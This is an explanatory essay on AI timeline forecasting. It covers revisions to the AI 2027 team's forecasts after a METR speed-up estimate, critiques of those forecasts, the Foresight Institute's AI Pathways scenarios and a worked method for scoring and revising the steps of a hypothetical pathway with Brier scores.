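Three months later the team changed its forecasts sharply. METR had spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and estimated that the company's progress since October 2025 had been about 1.9 times as fast as before. It guessed that AI now caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI was therefore multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. On this measure, real progress was five months ahead of the scenario. The team's August model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

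All of the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They define this as the point where a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's forecast |
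|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | Median 2028 |
| December 2025 | AI that could replace a company's programmers | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The same | Likely in 2027 |

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) records the forecast's move from late 2029 to mid-2028 and gives reasons for it, which is good practice. But the rows of its table do not all describe the same event, so they can't show a single trend. An assumption behind the forecasts also changed in August. Before then, the team had not made clear whether the forecasts allowed for governments slowing AI down, and some members had assumed that they did not. Since then the forecasts have excluded such slowdowns, so anyone who expects one would put the real dates later.

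The new forecasts rely heavily on METR's estimate of 1.9, which is uncertain. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about how hard the test questions are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. If AI's share stays at 80%, its contribution to the pace could be anywhere from 1.08 times, which is very little change, to 2.5 times. The public version of METR's report also leaves out the evidence for ruling out computing power as the cause.

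Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents can complete 80% of the time has grown far more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam and METR looked at different companies and quantities, so Anthropic's test scores may well be rising faster than in *AI 2027* while OpenAI's agents lag behind it on everyday research.

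### Questions attached to desired futures

*AI 2027* left most of the checking to its own team and interested readers. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, asked the public to judge milestones in its AI Pathways project. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote the project's two scenarios after interviewing experts. In the Tool AI Pathway, people get many of the benefits of AGI from powerful systems that have little freedom to act and remain under human control. In the d/acc Pathway, decentralised groups develop technologies that favour defence and cooperation. The forecasting platform Metaculus hosted questions on milestones in both scenarios. A $5,000 prize went to the eight people with the best comments rather than the best forecasts.

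A low forecast can show which milestone needs the most work. It does not show that the story is bad, because both scenarios describe futures that somebody wants. A high forecast is harder to interpret, because a milestone can also occur in worlds that are nothing like the scenario. If forecasters give cheap home batteries a 70% chance, they may expect a decentralised future, or they could just expect batteries to get cheaper. To learn about the pathway, the organisers would have to ask for the probability of each milestone given the earlier ones.

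The discussion of the launch also shows why a time horizon matters. According to the report, nearly every expert interviewed preferred Tool AI, "at least for the near term". One reader was surprised, because only one of 39 voters in his own survey had favoured banning AI agents, though he noted that his question implied a permanent ban. Erkers and Petrini's project had asked about an interim arrangement, and someone from the project suggested in reply that a permanent one might have drawn very different reactions.

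### Scoring the early steps

An analyst can start checking a pathway years before it ends by scoring each step once its deadline has passed. The Brier rule uses the squared error, so lower scores are better. In the invented pathway, the first step has a probability of 0.7, so the forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if developers weaken their safety tests by the end of 2028, and 0.7² = 0.49 if they don't.

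Under this rule, an estimator gets the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes 0.7 and reports 0.7, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 0.9 to sound decisive, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as if she had answered 0.5 to every question.

Suppose the first step happens, but operators have not given AI agents broad authority by the end of 2030. The forecast for the second step, 0.6 given the first, scores 0.36, and the average for the two steps is 0.225. A rival who forecast 0.5 for both steps would score 0.25. Two questions are far too few to show who forecasts better, so the analyst should also register smaller questions with earlier deadlines, such as whether any grid operator in a G7 country runs a public trial of unsupervised agents by the end of 2027.

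Forecasts for later steps apply only if the earlier steps happen. If no operator hands over authority, the 0.5 forecast that errors will go unnoticed can't be scored, and the analyst should mark it void. Counting it as a success because the harm did not occur would make her record look better than it is.

### Revising the later steps

When the first step happens, the analyst removes its 0.7 from the multiplication, and the pathway probability rises from 2.5% to 3.6%. If the next three steps also happen, the probability rises to 6%, then 12%, then 30%. These increases follow from the original estimates.

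She should then ask whether the way a step happened changes the probabilities of the remaining steps. Suppose the weakened tests cause a scandal, and parliament makes grid operators keep staff who can run the network by hand. She lowers the probability of the fourth step, in which withdrawal becomes too costly, from 0.4 to 0.2. The pathway probability is now 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 1.8%, which is lower than it was at the start even though the first step happened.

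A public log keeps these changes separate. This one is invented:

| Date | What changed | Pathway probability |
|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | The first step happened by its deadline | 2.5% to 3.6% |
| January 2029 | A new staffing law lowered the fourth step to 0.2 | 3.6% to 1.8% |
| June 2029 | The third step now requires operators to miss a third of serious errors, not half, which raised it to 0.6 | 1.8% to 2.2%, not comparable |

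The last change raises the number even though nothing in the world has changed, so the analyst should keep scoring the old version too, as she should when a step arrives late. If the developers weaken their tests in March 2029, the original forecast has failed and scores 0.49, even if she publishes a new version with later deadlines. The AI Futures Project treats delays as a slower pace, which is useful for estimating dates, but a scenario can't turn out wrong if its deadlines can always be extended.

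Publishing percentiles makes revisions easier to judge. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* revises a month-old forecast of METR's longest time horizon at the end of 2026, which had a median of 24 hours and a 20th percentile of about 15 hours. Readers can see how far the new evidence lay from the old median and whether it fell outside the range.

### What early success can show

The early steps of a pathway are often the easiest to predict because they mostly extend current trends. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a reader's assessment, found that events in the story's first few months were only about a month late, but noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify. The AI 2027 team makes a similar point about some of its successes.

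People who disagree about how a scenario ends may agree about its early stages. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to take a long time, because she thinks benchmark scores are weak evidence of how close it is. This is a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. If both sides predicted the same benchmark scores, getting those scores won't show which side is right.

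Suppose we trust two experts equally, and one gives the last step of a pathway a 30% chance while the other gives it 1%. The average is 15.5%. The first expert gave the early steps an 80% chance, and the second gave them 70%. If the early steps happen, our trust in the first expert rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7), or 53%, and the average rises only to 16.5%. The early steps would be much stronger evidence for the first expert's view if the second had given them a 10% chance. Before publishing, the analyst should therefore look for early events on which the experts disagree strongly.

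Learning whether the pathway happened will not settle whether 2.5% was right either. Suppose a rival analyst had said 10%. If the pathway does not happen, the first analyst scores 0.0006 and the rival 0.01, but the outcome favours the first analyst's estimate by only 0.975 to 0.90, which is very weak evidence. If the pathway does happen, the outcome favours the rival's estimate by 4 to 1. That should shift opinion towards the rival, but it would not prove that 2.5% was wrong, because events with that probability happen about one time in 40.

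Researchers can test many such forecasts together. If 40 independent pathways each have a 2.5% chance of happening, there is a 36% chance that none of them happens. If each has a 10% chance, that figure drops to 1.5%. This test is harder to apply to AI scenarios because their pathways are not independent. Most depend on the same few companies, so one surprise in those companies' progress can make many forecasts wrong at once.
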